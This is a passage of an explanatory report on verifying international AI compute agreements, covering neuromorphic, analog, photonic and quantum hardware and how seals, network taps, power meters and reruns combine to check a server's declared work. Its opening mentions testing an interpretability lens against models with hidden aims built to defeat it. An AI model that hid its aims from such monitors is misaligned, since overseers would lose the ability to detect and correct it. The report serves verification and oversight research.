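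The hardware can then show that the agreed lens processed genuine activations and found none of the agreed words. The parties must still choose those words and decide how strongly one must appear to count as a warning. The hardware also cannot show that a model has no plan just because the lens found none of the words. To establish that, the verifier would need to test the lens on models with known hidden aims, preferably ones whose makers had tried to defeat it.

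## Neuromorphic, analog and quantum hardware

Most of the methods so far depend on the A100 being a digital chip. A verifier can take a digest of its memory because the memory holds exact bits, and can rerun its work because another A100 produces the same bits under the same conditions. Other kinds of hardware may lack these properties. Neuromorphic chips imitate features of the brain, such as neurons that communicate in short pulses. Analog chips represent numbers as continuously varying quantities, such as electric current or the strength of a beam of light. Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1.

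A verifier could ask five questions about any neuromorphic, analog or quantum device. Does it have a discrete state to hash? Can it repeat a run exactly? Can someone read its state without disturbing it? Does it change as it runs? Does its energy use increase with the amount of computation?

| Substrate | State to hash | Exact repeat | Harmless reading | Changes as it runs | Energy follows work |
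|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Yes | Yes, under fixed conditions | Yes | Only if software changes the data | Loosely |
| Digital neuromorphic chip | Yes | On some chips | Yes | Yes, if it learns | Follows the number of spikes |
| Mixed-signal chip | Digital settings only | No | Mostly | Slightly, or more if it learns | Not established |
| Memristor crossbar | No | No | At low voltage | Yes, by drift | Depends on weights and inputs |
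| Photonic processor | Digital settings only | No | Mostly | With temperature | Loosely, since the laser stays on |
| Quantum computer | No | Only the odds of each result | No | Yes, as errors build up | Loosely, since control and cooling run constantly |

### Digital chips that compute with spikes

Loihi 2, made by Intel, and SpiNNaker2, developed by TU Dresden and the University of Manchester, are digital chips for spiking neural networks. A spiking neuron sends a pulse, called a spike, only after enough input has built up, whereas a neuron in an ordinary neural network passes on a number at every step. Both chips keep the weights in small memories close to the circuits that update the neurons, so they move less data than a chip with a separate main memory.

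The most common model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds its inputs to a running total, called its potential, that leaks away over time. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. Suppose the threshold is 1, the leak is 10% per step, and each step adds 0.4. If the chip checks the threshold before applying the leak, the potential at each check is 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08, so the neuron fires at the third step. If it applies the leak first, the values are 0.36, 0.68, 0.98 and 1.24, and the neuron fires at the fourth. *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* (Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of difference between simulators that were supposed to run the same neuron.

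A neuromorphic chip is event-driven, so a neuron with no incoming spikes causes little work, whereas an A100 GPU uses energy even to multiply zeros. A power meter might therefore reveal more about a computation on a neuromorphic chip than on a GPU, and there is some evidence that energy use does follow the spikes. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's security research, describes an attack that alters a spiking network's inputs to waste energy. The altered inputs caused 1.7–2.5 times as many spikes and increased energy use by a factor of 1.4–2.2, while accuracy stayed the same.

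Because a neuromorphic chip's energy use depends on how many spikes its inputs cause, the same number of answers can take very different amounts of energy. On the A100, changing the values multiplied altered the energy per operation by a factor of at most 1.88, so the uncertainty for a neuromorphic chip is at least as large. An operator could declare work that should cause many spikes, choose inputs that cause few, and use the leftover energy for undeclared work. A trustworthy count of spikes would help more than a count of answers. A bound on undeclared work has been published for the A100, but there appears to be no published equivalent for a neuromorphic chip.

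Digital neuromorphic chips store their weights as ordinary bits, so a verifier can hash them. But some of these chips, including Loihi 2, can change their weights while they run. A common rule for doing this, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a connection if the incoming spike arrives just before the neuron fires and weakens it if the spike arrives just after. If even one weight changes from 20 to 21, a digest taken at start-up, as in a measured boot, no longer matches the chip's memory. A new digest would show that something had changed, but not whether the chip had adapted to its users in a permitted way or the operator had trained it for a forbidden task.

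If a chip learns during normal use, the two sides need to define more precisely what it means to claim that it "trained nothing". They could agree to switch learning off and have the chip attest to that setting. Or they could list which weights may change and under which rule. The operator would then record the starting weights and the time of every incoming spike, and the verifier would replay the record to check whether it produces the final weights.

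Replay looks feasible on Loihi 2 because its results match those of Intel's simulator bit for bit, although Pedersen and colleagues tested trained networks and not learning. Replay is harder on SpiNNaker2 because its parts don't share a clock, so the order of events can vary slightly between runs. If two spikes switch order, the learning rule may weaken a connection it would otherwise have strengthened, and two runs of the same computation could end with different weights even without tampering.

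### Letting electrical laws do the arithmetic

A crossbar is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a small device at each crossing. The device is often a memristor, whose resistance depends on past voltages and currents, so it can store a weight without power. Engineers usually describe it by its conductance, the inverse of resistance. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance times the voltage across it. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents from all the devices on a vertical wire add up. If the voltages represent inputs and the conductances represent weights, the total current in each column is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, which a neural network needs to compute.

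Suppose a crossbar has two rows and two columns, and we apply 0.2 volts to the first row and 0.1 volts to the second. Conductances are in microsiemens, so the currents are in microamps. The second half of the table shows the same crossbar when each device's conductance is 5% away from its intended value.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended conductances | 10 and 30 | 20 and 40 |
| Intended current | 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 | 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 8 |
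| Actual conductances | 10.5 and 31.5 | 21 and 38 |
| Actual current | 0.2 × 10.5 + 0.1 × 31.5 = 5.25 | 0.2 × 21 + 0.1 × 38 = 8 |

The first output is 5% too high. The second is exactly right because the errors in its two devices cancel. A correct output therefore does not show that the weights match the declared ones, and the verifier would have to try several different inputs.

Subtracting currents can also increase the relative error. A conductance cannot be negative, so designers often represent a negative weight by subtracting one column's current from another's. Here, subtracting the first column's current from the second's should give 8 − 5 = 3. If both devices in the first column were 5% too high and both in the second 5% too low, the result would be 7.6 − 5.25 = 2.35, or 22% too low.

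A verifier can't usefully hash the conductances, because it would first have to round them to whole numbers, and a device close to a rounding boundary might round differently from one reading to the next. The conductances also drift. If every device lost 2% of its conductance in a day, the first output would fall from 5.25 to about 5.15 even though nobody had changed the weights. The drift rate varies between materials and with temperature, so a verifier would need figures for the particular device.

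A low voltage can be used to read a memristor's conductance, but a higher voltage may change it. Even accessing one cell can affect its neighbours, because heat spreads between them. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a simulated attack, NeuroHammer, that flipped 70% of the targeted bits with fewer than 10,000 accesses. They caution that the result depends heavily on the device's shape and materials, and that study did not confirm it on a physical crossbar.

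Photonic processors do similar arithmetic with light. An interferometer splits a beam in two and recombines the halves, which strengthen or cancel each other depending on their relative phase. Small heaters set the weight by adjusting this phase. The operator's digital heater settings are easy to hash, but they do not fully determine what the chip does, because tiny flaws in the light channels also shift the phase.

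Noise also makes exact repetition difficult. In *Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions* (2025), Sarantoglou, Da Ros and colleagues used a commercial photonic chip to clean up a signal that had travelled through 25 kilometres of optical fibre. The circuit they programmed on the chip let through only about 0.6% of the light, so they had to amplify what was left. They also averaged up to five recordings to reduce the noise.

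### Calibrating chips one at a time

BrainScaleS-2, a mixed-signal chip from Heidelberg University, computes with analog circuits but communicates digitally. *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (Kuhn, Klein and Fröning, 2023) explains how it multiplies. The weight sets the size of a current *I*, and the input sets the time *t* that it flows. The product is the charge, *Q* = *I* × *t*. The charges from many pulses collect on a capacitor, and a converter turns the final voltage into one of 256 digital values.

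The order of inputs matters much more here than on a GPU. If several large inputs arrive close together, the circuit has no time to recover and adds the wrong amount of charge. Charge also leaks from the capacitor, so early inputs fade more than late ones. When Kuhn and colleagues gave BrainScaleS-2 the same pairs of numbers in different orders, the outputs varied widely. Rounding makes order matter on digital chips too, but they point out that the effect usually takes far more additions to become noticeable. A verifier who reruns an analog computation therefore needs to know the order and timing of the inputs as well as their values.

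Each chip also has its own manufacturing flaws. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) reports that small differences between transistors make every neuron and synapse respond differently to the same input. Calibration routines adjust digital settings on the chip to even out the responses of all 512 neurons. For the circuits that time the input pulses, calibration cut the variation to 0.3 nanoseconds. In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024), researchers calibrated the firing rates on each chip separately and stored the results. It was more important for the neurons' firing rates to match in the middle of their range than at the extremes, so a verifier who tested only typical inputs could miss larger differences at the extremes.

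Calibration works because most of the variation between circuits is fixed, which is why *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023), on the first-generation BrainScaleS system, calls it "fixed-pattern noise". The remaining variation is harder to remove. In that system, most of it came from analog parameter storage, which gave slightly different values from one trial to the next, according to *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017). Even on the newer chip, the 128 calibrated neurons in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (2022) reproduced the intended firing patterns with small differences in the number and timing of spikes.

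A digest could cover only part of the first-generation system. *Accelerated physical emulation of Bayesian inference in spiking neural networks* (2018) describes a silicon wafer with 384 chips, each with 512 neurons and 220 synapses per neuron. The weights are 4-bit numbers in digital memory, so the whole wafer holds about 22 megabytes of them, which a computer could hash in a fraction of a second. But the neurons' parameters, such as how fast they leak, are stored in analog memory cells. The verifier can hash the values the operator requested, but not the values the cells actually hold.

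The digest would also have to cover the calibration data, since an operator could alter what a chip computes by changing its calibration without changing the weights. These data differ for every chip, so there can be no published reference value to compare them with. The verifier would need to watch the calibration or repeat it.

The verifier could check the answers from the operator's chip by running each sampled input on that chip many times. Averaging 100 runs reduces random noise by a factor of ten. Averaging does not remove the fixed differences between chips, so a rerun on the verifier's own BrainScaleS-2 would still need a wide tolerance.

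A software copy of the chip is another option. Kuhn and colleagues trained a separate neural network to imitate each of 256 neurons on one chip, then added random noise at the level they had observed. This method needs new recordings and training for each chip, unlike Cankaya's emulator for NVIDIA chips, which can reproduce any chip of a supported model. The copy also predicts a range of likely outputs, so a small change to the weights might go unnoticed.

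These chips still hold few weights. BrainScaleS-2 has 131,072 synapses and uses two for each weight that can be negative. Our 70-billion-weight model would need about a million of these chips, unless the operator kept reloading the weights.

### Weights that work in only one device

In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed accepting the flaws of individual devices and letting a model learn to use them. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes him as calling the resulting computation "mortal" because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because the same program and weights can run on another copy of the machine.

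Suppose, for example, that the first device in the crossbar described earlier always has a conductance 5% above its setting. Training the model on this crossbar would then give the device a setting of about 9.5, to produce the conductance of 10 that the model needs. If the operator copied that setting to a second crossbar, where the same device comes out 5% below its setting, the conductance would be only about 9. This weight would be off by about 10% in the copied model, and millions of such errors could make the model useless.

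A digest of the settings therefore no longer identifies a model, because the two crossbars compute different functions with identical settings and would need different settings to compute the same function. An approver would have to test a particular device and approve the model only on that device.

Mortality also rules out ordinary re-execution, because the verifier has no second device on which the weights work. The verifier could supervise reruns of samples on the operator's device, but the evidence would then come from the hardware under suspicion. Mortality does give some protection against theft, because stolen weights are of little use on other hardware, but a thief with access to the device's answers could still train another device to imitate them.

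Kleiner distinguishes two interpretations of Hinton's idea of mortal computation. Under the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know. A verifier could then, in principle, test the device until they could describe it completely, and run that description on a digital computer. Under the second, the computation relies on physical properties that no standard digital model captures, so even a perfect description might not be enough to reproduce it digitally. Existing analog chips fit the first interpretation fairly well, apart from their noise, but describing one in enough detail is slow.

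Hinton introduced mortal computation alongside a training method called forward-forward, which has no backward pass. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) notes that this method needs two forward passes per step and that the paper's own extension needs three. Training this way would still take more computation than inference, but it would consist of the same kind of operation. A monitor that had learned to identify training by its alternating forward and backward passes might therefore miss it.

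### Moving a network between chips

A network trained for one digital neuromorphic chip is supposed to be transferable to other hardware, but it may not work on a different chip because designers have chosen different neuron rules and number formats. Pedersen and colleagues created the Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation (NIR) to make networks portable. It describes a network as a graph of standard parts, such as a leaky integrator, and gives an equation for how each part changes over time. Each platform approximates these equations in its own way.

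The same networks ran on seven simulators and four chips, excluding platforms that lacked a required part. A network that recognises handwritten digits transferred well, scoring 97.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points and a low of 95.4%. This network passes information in one direction only, and its output depends mainly on how often its neurons fire.

The results were much worse for a recurrent network that recognised Braille letters. One version scored 95.0% on the simulator where it was trained, 85.0% on SpiNNaker2 and 48.6% on Loihi 2. Neurons in a recurrent network feed back into each other, so small differences in when one fires affect later spikes. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the mismatched results to different neuron rules, rounding and, on some chips, variation between runs.

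The Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation (NIR) could identify the declared network without tying it to one chip. But two platforms that correctly run the same network can disagree on half the answers, so agreement with the NIR graph is too loose a test. Where possible, the verifier should compare a chip's output with that of its own simulator. Loihi 2 did badly on the Braille task but matched its simulator exactly, so a verifier rerunning the work on that simulator would correctly conclude that the chip had done what it was programmed to do.

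### Device flaws as fingerprints

The flaws that prevent copying can also identify a device. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that even its maker can't reproduce. While the device is still in trusted hands, someone sends it a set of inputs, called challenges, and records the string of bits it returns for each, called a response. Later, the verifier repeats a challenge and checks that the response is close to the recorded one.

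The match can't be exact because noise flips some of the bits. Two unrelated 256-bit responses should differ in about 128 bits, while two responses from the same device should differ in only a few. The verifier sets a limit between these numbers on how many bits may differ. With a low limit, it will sometimes reject the right device, while a high limit makes it easier for a wrong device to pass.

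In the experiment by Sarantoglou and colleagues, the photonic chip served as a physical unclonable function (PUF) while it did its normal work. A digital program at the end of the system learned weights to correct the signal. These weights depended on flaws in the light channels, and the researchers turned the weights into 256-bit keys. In the example they plot, they estimate that the chances of a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are each about 2 in 10 million. Their best settings gave lower error rates.

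These estimates come from curves fitted to the data, since the experiment had far too few trials to count errors that rare. The experiment also used only one chip and simulated the differences between chips by changing its phase settings. The result therefore needs confirmation on more real chips.

Sorrentino and colleagues report mixed results for memristors. A PUF on one fabricated chip had 1% of its bits wrong at 85°C. In another study, researchers told devices apart with 97% accuracy, but only after excluding unstable cells. Many designs exist only in simulation, and few studies have tested the combined effects of age, temperature and repeated use on fabricated chips. If a chip's fingerprint changes with age, a verifier could wrongly conclude that an honest operator has swapped its hardware.

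A working physical unclonable function (PUF) would confirm only the first part of the operator's claim, that the work ran on a particular machine. The device gives the same fingerprint whether or not its owner has loaded a forbidden model.

### Attestation and security so far

*Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (Pavanello, Marchand and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan that would also check the software on a photonic neuromorphic accelerator with a built-in photonic PUF. The verifier sends a challenge and a timestamp, and the PUF's response determines a random order in which the device must hash its memory blocks. Each block's hash includes a fresh PUF response and the previous hash. The verifier calculates the expected result from its own copy of the memory and a model of the PUF, and rejects an answer that is wrong or late. The time limit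 is meant to stop the device from hiding altered memory while it computes the hashes.

The plan makes strong assumptions. Its noise correction must be perfect, because one wrong bit in a PUF response would change every later hash. The plan also assumes that the operator cannot build a model of the PUF like the verifier's, even though the operator owns the device and can send it unlimited challenges. The hash covers only digital memory, so it would not reveal a change in the analog parts of the accelerator, such as a heater that no longer produces the phase shift its setting calls for.

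CONVOLVE, an EU project on processors for small devices, has a working trusted execution environment, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The environment runs on an ordinary processor core. *Multi-Partner Project* (Argo, Corporaal and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's wider aim of protecting these devices, including their neural-network weights, from attackers with physical access.

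There appears to be no published attestation scheme for Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 or BrainScaleS-2, or for the analog state of any neuromorphic chip. Sorrentino and colleagues, who surveyed research up to June 2026, found that the field still lacks widely accepted threat models and standard security tests. Most of the attacks they describe exist only as simulations or concepts. A verifier would therefore have little basis for judging how hard it would be to fake one of these chips.

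The operator has its own reason to be cautious about precise power readings. CORDIS reports that CONVOLVE's researchers extracted a network's weights from crossbars by analysing their power use. The current in a crossbar depends directly on the stored weights, so precise readings could reveal much more than they do on a GPU.

### Analog computing still needs an encoding

In analog hardware, the physical process seems much closer to the computation than in digital hardware. The currents in our crossbar produce the sum directly by adding together, without binary digits or logic gates in between. Pedersen and colleagues similarly describe neuromorphic computing as using processes in which "time represents itself".

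A verifier who knows the crossbar's four conductances can predict its output currents for any pair of input voltages, without a compiler or an instruction set. But someone still has to decide what the voltages and currents stand for. An output of 5 microamps could mean 5, 50 or −5. If the two columns output 5 and 8 microamps, the designer can subtract the first from the second to get 3, or keep them separate as the pair 5 and 8.

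The physics does limit these choices. Suppose each voltage or current must be proportional to the number it represents, but we may choose a different scale for each of the four wires. We could then change any one of the four weights, but not the ratio (10 × 40) / (20 × 30) = 2/3, because each scale appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels out. Similarly, no relabelling could turn our AND gate into XOR. An encoding that used logarithms could change the ratio, so the two sides would have to rule it out in advance.

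A recording of a network's spikes also cannot settle whether the network carries information in how often a neuron fires or in exactly when it fires. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues, Loihi 2 produced each spike one step later than most other platforms. Its outputs are the same as theirs if the information is in the firing rate, but every output is wrong if the information is in absolute spike times.

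On a digital chip, 0.70 and 0.71 volts are the same symbol, but on an analog chip they may be two different numbers, or the same number with noise. The operator and verifier would therefore have to agree on how large a voltage difference counts as a different number, and that tolerance would depend on the device, its age and its temperature.

### Checking a quantum computer without one

The physical state of a quantum computer is even less useful as evidence, because measuring it destroys it. A standard measurement of a qubit in the state α₀|0⟩ + α₁|1⟩ gives 0 with probability |α₀|² and 1 with probability |α₁|². The qubit is then in the state |0⟩ or |1⟩, matching the result, and the original α₀ and α₁ are lost.

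For example, a qubit might be in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 or (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. A standard measurement gives 0 half the time in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. A Hadamard measurement always gives 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. The verifier can perform only one of these measurements on a given qubit, and quantum mechanics does not allow it to copy an unknown state first, so it cannot read out the state to hash it.

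Some of a quantum computer's answers are easy to check. If it factors a large number, anyone can multiply the factors. For many other problems, nobody knows a quick check, and repeating the calculation on an ordinary computer would take far too long. Early methods for checking such calculations required the verifier to have a small quantum computer or to question two quantum computers that could not communicate. Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, showed how a verifier with only an ordinary computer could check a single quantum computer.

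Mahadev's verifier first turns the claimed answer into a set of constraints on some qubits. If the answer is right, some state nearly satisfies them all; otherwise, every state violates them by a detectable amount. The verifier can estimate the violation from standard and Hadamard measurements, but the operator has to perform these and might lie about the results. The protocol uses an exchange of four messages to prevent such lies.

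1. For each qubit, the verifier secretly chooses a standard or Hadamard measurement and sends a function that takes a bit *b* and a string *x*. If it wants a Hadamard measurement, every output of the function comes from two inputs, one with *b* = 0 and string *x*₀ and one with *b* = 1 and string *x*₁. If it wants a standard measurement, every output comes from only one input. The operator can't tell which type it has received, but the verifier has a secret "trapdoor" that lets it work backwards from any output.
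2. The operator prepares its qubits and applies the functions to them, together with a combination of all possible strings. It measures only the outputs and sends them to the verifier, which commits it to a state.
3. The verifier chooses at random between a test and a Hadamard round.
4. In a test, the operator measures what remains in the standard way and sends *b* and *x*, and the verifier checks that they give the output from step 2. In a Hadamard round, the operator sends a bit *b*′ and a string *d* from Hadamard measurements.

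In a Hadamard round, the verifier decodes the results. Where it needed a standard measurement, it ignores the new data and uses the trapdoor to find *b* from the output. Where it needed a Hadamard measurement, it counts the positions where *x*₀ and *x*₁ differ and *d* has a 1. If the count is odd, it flips *b*′.

Suppose *x*₀ = 101, *x*₁ = 011, *d* = 010 and *b*′ = 0. The two strings differ in the first and second positions. *d* has a single 1 in those positions, so the verifier flips *b*′ and records a result of 1. The operator cannot find both *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it can't predict whether the verifier will flip *b*′ and therefore can't choose a false *b*′ that leads to the result it wants.

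This argument assumes that a problem called learning with errors is too hard even for quantum computers. The problem is to find a secret list of numbers from many slightly wrong sums of those numbers. Nobody has proved that it is hard, but newer encryption methods rely on the same assumption. An operator that found a fast way to solve it could pass the check with a false answer.

According to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019), a cheating operator has at most about a 3/4 chance of passing a single run of the basic protocol. The chance of passing 20 separate runs is at most about 0.3% (0.75²⁰), and the chance of passing 50 is below one in a million. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) showed how to replace the exchange of messages with a single proof after an initial set-up, with a negligible chance of error.

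The protocol gives the quantum computer more work, because the computer must apply the cryptographic functions to its qubits without disturbing them. The extra work matters because quantum devices are still expensive and difficult to build and run, as *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) notes.

A verifier using Mahadev's protocol can check a quantum computation without knowing whether the qubits are trapped atoms or superconducting circuits, and without placing a sensor near them. But as with a zero-knowledge proof, passing the check does not show which machine found the answer or what else the operator's own machine did.

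## Combining the evidence for one claim

The eight A100s in our example are digital chips that can repeat a computation exactly under fixed conditions, so a verifier can use most of the methods described so far. The operator claims that the server ran an approved language model for 24 hours at 40% of its fp16 capacity and trained nothing. No single method can check that whole claim, so the verifier has to combine several, and the order matters because some checks are only useful after others.

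### Checking the server step by step

Inspectors start with the machine because an A100 cannot sign a statement about its own software. They open the server, record the serial numbers of the eight chips, look for extra processors or hidden connections, and run a test multiplication on each chip. The speed and rounding should match those of a genuine A100. They then close the server with seals that break if someone opens it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, suggests surrounding the hardware with overlapping sensors, such as cameras, acoustic detectors and accelerometers, which could detect tampering without showing what the chips are computing. Inspectors would return at random times and whenever the operator had to replace a failed part.

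The two sides then choose which components to trust. The verifier relies on a network tap on the server's only data cable, a meter on its power supply, and a second A100 server (the reference server) in an isolated room. It does not rely on the eight chips, their driver or the operator's logs. The operator has to trust the verifier's equipment too. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, openly published designs for taps and sensors, and that the operator take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. In the isolated room, the verifier supplies and runs the computers, while the operator controls what leaves, including any storage devices that people carry.

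The verifier can also limit how much data the server sends out, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates as one of the most feasible approaches. If our server generates 60 million answer tokens a day at about four bytes each, it sends 240 megabytes a day, or less than 3 kilobytes per second. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data. With a limit of 28 kilobytes per second, ten times the rate required to send the answers, sending one 140-gigabyte set of updates to a 70-billion-weight model would take about 58 days. The limit would make it very hard for the server to join a larger training run, although better methods of distributed training could make the limit less effective. The server's eight chips could still train a model by themselves.

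While the server works, the tap sends digests of its traffic to the verifier. Every hour, the operator also commits to its records of prompts, answers, batch sizes and random seeds. Committing only once a day would give it more time to invent records. After the last commitment, the verifier picks 300 records at random, compares them with the tap's digests and reruns them on the reference server. If 1% of the records were false, this check would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

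The verifier uses the power readings only after the reruns. The reruns reduce the undeclared work that the meter cannot rule out from 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations to 6.4 × 10¹⁹. The lower figure is still about three-quarters of the declared work, and it requires the verifier to know the chips' clock speed and voltage. The verifier could also monitor the supply current. In a test on one H200, such a monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods with training. Because detailed power readings can leak secrets, the device that analyses them should stay in the operator's building and send out only its alarms.

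| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Sign of a violation | Honest cause of the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work ran on this machine | Serial numbers, seals, cameras, test multiplications | A broken seal, an unknown chip, or a test that runs at the wrong speed | A technician replaced a failed chip, or a chip slowed down because it was hot |
| The machine ran the approved model | Reruns with the approved weights | Answers that the reference server cannot reproduce | A wrongly recorded batch size, a new driver version, or a defective core |
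| The declared work took place | Hourly commitments, the tap's digests, sampled reruns | A record without matching traffic, or traffic without a record | A user disconnected, or the tap and the server had different clock times |
| Nothing else ran | Power and current readings, limits on outgoing data, timed puzzles for idle chips | Energy or computing time that the declared work does not explain | A software update, inefficient code, or unusual overhead after a cold start |

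Some rows need evidence from other rows. A successful rerun shows that the approved model gives a certain answer, but another machine could have computed that answer. The seal and the tap make using another machine harder, because the answer would have to enter the server through the tapped cable, and the operator would have to explain the incoming traffic.

The last row is the weakest, because nobody can yet confirm an A100's clock speed and voltage, and the current monitor is almost untested. With the evidence available now, a verifier could say with some confidence that the declared work took place on this server, but could not confidently rule out that the server did training.

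### Investigating a discrepancy

Every sign of a violation in the table can also have an innocent explanation, so an agreement needs a procedure for distinguishing violations from innocent cases. Baker and colleagues propose a series of escalating responses. The verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the problem, then demands more intrusive checks on that part of the work. If the matter is still unclear, it can demand a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. They note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Without a similar rule, an operator could avoid any difficult question by refusing to answer.

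Suppose the current monitor raises an alarm from 14:05 to 14:15, and the operator says it was installing an update and compiling new kernels. If that is true, the tap's digests should match a download shortly before 14:05. The verifier can compile the same code on the reference server and compare the current readings, and rerun more of the answers from just before and after the alarm. If the operator had declared the update that morning, the alarm would hardly need investigating.

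The two sides also need a threshold for how many mismatches in a day should prompt a closer look. If reruns wrongly reject 1% of honest answers, and all 300 answers checked in a day are honest, ten or more would fail by chance only about one day in a thousand, so ten would be a reasonable threshold. This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated. But one defective core could cause ten mismatches in an afternoon, so the verifier should first check whether they all came from the same chip.

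### When two checks count as two

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of hidden training runs. If their failures are independent, they will both miss a run only 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. But if both get their data from one compromised chip, a false reading that defeats one will defeat the other, and together they will still miss 10%. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a similar calculation, in which an operator has a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another. The chance of getting past both is 1%, but only if the two are fully independent.

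Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose that one weakness, such as a seal that the operator can copy, defeats all the checks 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each check misses independently with a probability of about 5.3%, so each still misses 10% overall. Two checks together then miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%.

| Number of checks | All failures independent | Half of each check's failures shared | All failures shared |
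|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the middle column, adding more checks cannot bring the rate below 5%, so replacing the seal would help more than adding a tenth sensor.

Our plan has several weaknesses that each affect more than one kind of evidence. The reference server provides both the rerun results and the energy estimates, so an operator that tampered with it could corrupt both. An operator that can copy the seal can add hidden data and power cables at the same time. The verifier could reduce these risks by repeating some reruns on a machine from another supplier and by using separate inspectors for the seals and the meters.

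Even checks with nothing physical in common may fail together, because an operator skilled enough to disguise its power draw is probably also good at disguising its traffic. Random sampling is less vulnerable to this because the verifier randomly chooses which records to check. If the operator can't influence or predict that choice, skill won't help it guess which records need to be genuine.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of two independent checks wrongly flags 3% of honest periods, at least one will do so in 5.9% of them. Acting only when both raise an alarm would reduce false alarms to 0.09%, but it would miss 19% of hidden runs, because a run would escape if either check missed it. A sensible compromise is to let either alarm trigger a minor step, such as extra reruns, and to require both before making an accusation.

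The multiplication applies only to checks that cover the same way of cheating. If the operator has a 1% chance of hiding a training run on this server and a 50% chance of hiding another server, it will use the other server. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator could combine small violations, each below the limit, into a large one. They suggest setting the limit for each part of a regime at, for example, half the overall limit.

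### How published schemes combine layers

Each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues identify is a set of similar mechanisms, which together have to cover everything from false declarations to hidden machines:

1. Security features inside AI chips, which sign a record of the chip's work.
2. Network taps, with software that compares the traffic with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors such as power meters, combined with reruns on trusted computers.
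4. Whistleblower programmes, possibly with rewards and regular private meetings with the verifier.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence, including spying and intercepted communications.

Our plan for the server uses mostly the third layer and part of the second. The scheme is meant for much larger systems, with thousands of chips running for months. Baker and colleagues doubt that analog sensors would work for small systems, where a violation could fall within the margin of error.

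They call the six layers "largely independent", which seems truer of the technical layers than of the three that depend on people. A small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies all at once. This is harder in a large project, such as GPT-4, whose paper lists 287 contributors, but one or two technicians could run our server. The layers that depend on people can still strengthen the technical ones, because staff who helped fake a power reading could also report it.

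*Verification for International AI Governance* is less hopeful about whistleblowers. It expects them to help in open settings such as academic research, but not in military or secret government projects, where the state can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. It also deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
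- Better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

Its main design resembles Cankaya's, except that the operator brings the data behind its digests to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. The digests could come from confidential computing features in the chips or from special network hardware. A data centre could use both, with a separate root of trust for each, so that breaking one would not break the other. The operator could also delay revealing its data until the data was less sensitive, but a violation might then continue longer before anyone noticed.

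*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how long individual mechanisms would take to prepare. It emphasises that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors can count chips and read code today, although reading code exposes more secrets.

| Scheme | What it relies on | Readiness | How it protects secrets |
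|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Several layers, so that compliance doesn't depend on one | Staff-based layers need little preparation, but operators could probably get around the technical ones without much more research | Confidential computing, or isolated computers that release only small results |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Digests from chips or network hardware, a neutral data centre, and constant monitoring for tampering | Rules on data-centre computations are not verifiable now, but could be after five years of serious effort | The operator reveals data only inside the neutral data centre |
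| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Inspectors and cameras at first, better hardware later | Under a year for a chip registry or limits on data transfer, 1–5 years for partial reruns, 2–5 years for sealed chips with a second processor | Reruns in a trusted data centre that reports only a verdict, or limits on data transfer that need no access to code |

The two researchers who made the time estimates in the last row assumed political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates. In November 2024, they estimated that it would take one to four years to be able to use a trusted execution environment to confirm that a deployed model is the one that evaluators tested. They left open whether existing chips would be secure enough. By 2026, PAL*M could link an H100's answers to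 a digest of the model, which is consistent with the estimate. But the 2025 attacks on memory connections showed that the owner of such a machine can forge its reports.

The three reports broadly agree that the technology is immature but promising. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from unconnected groups, because Aaron Scher co-wrote two of them and Miles Brundage co-wrote a different two.

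### External equipment or new chips

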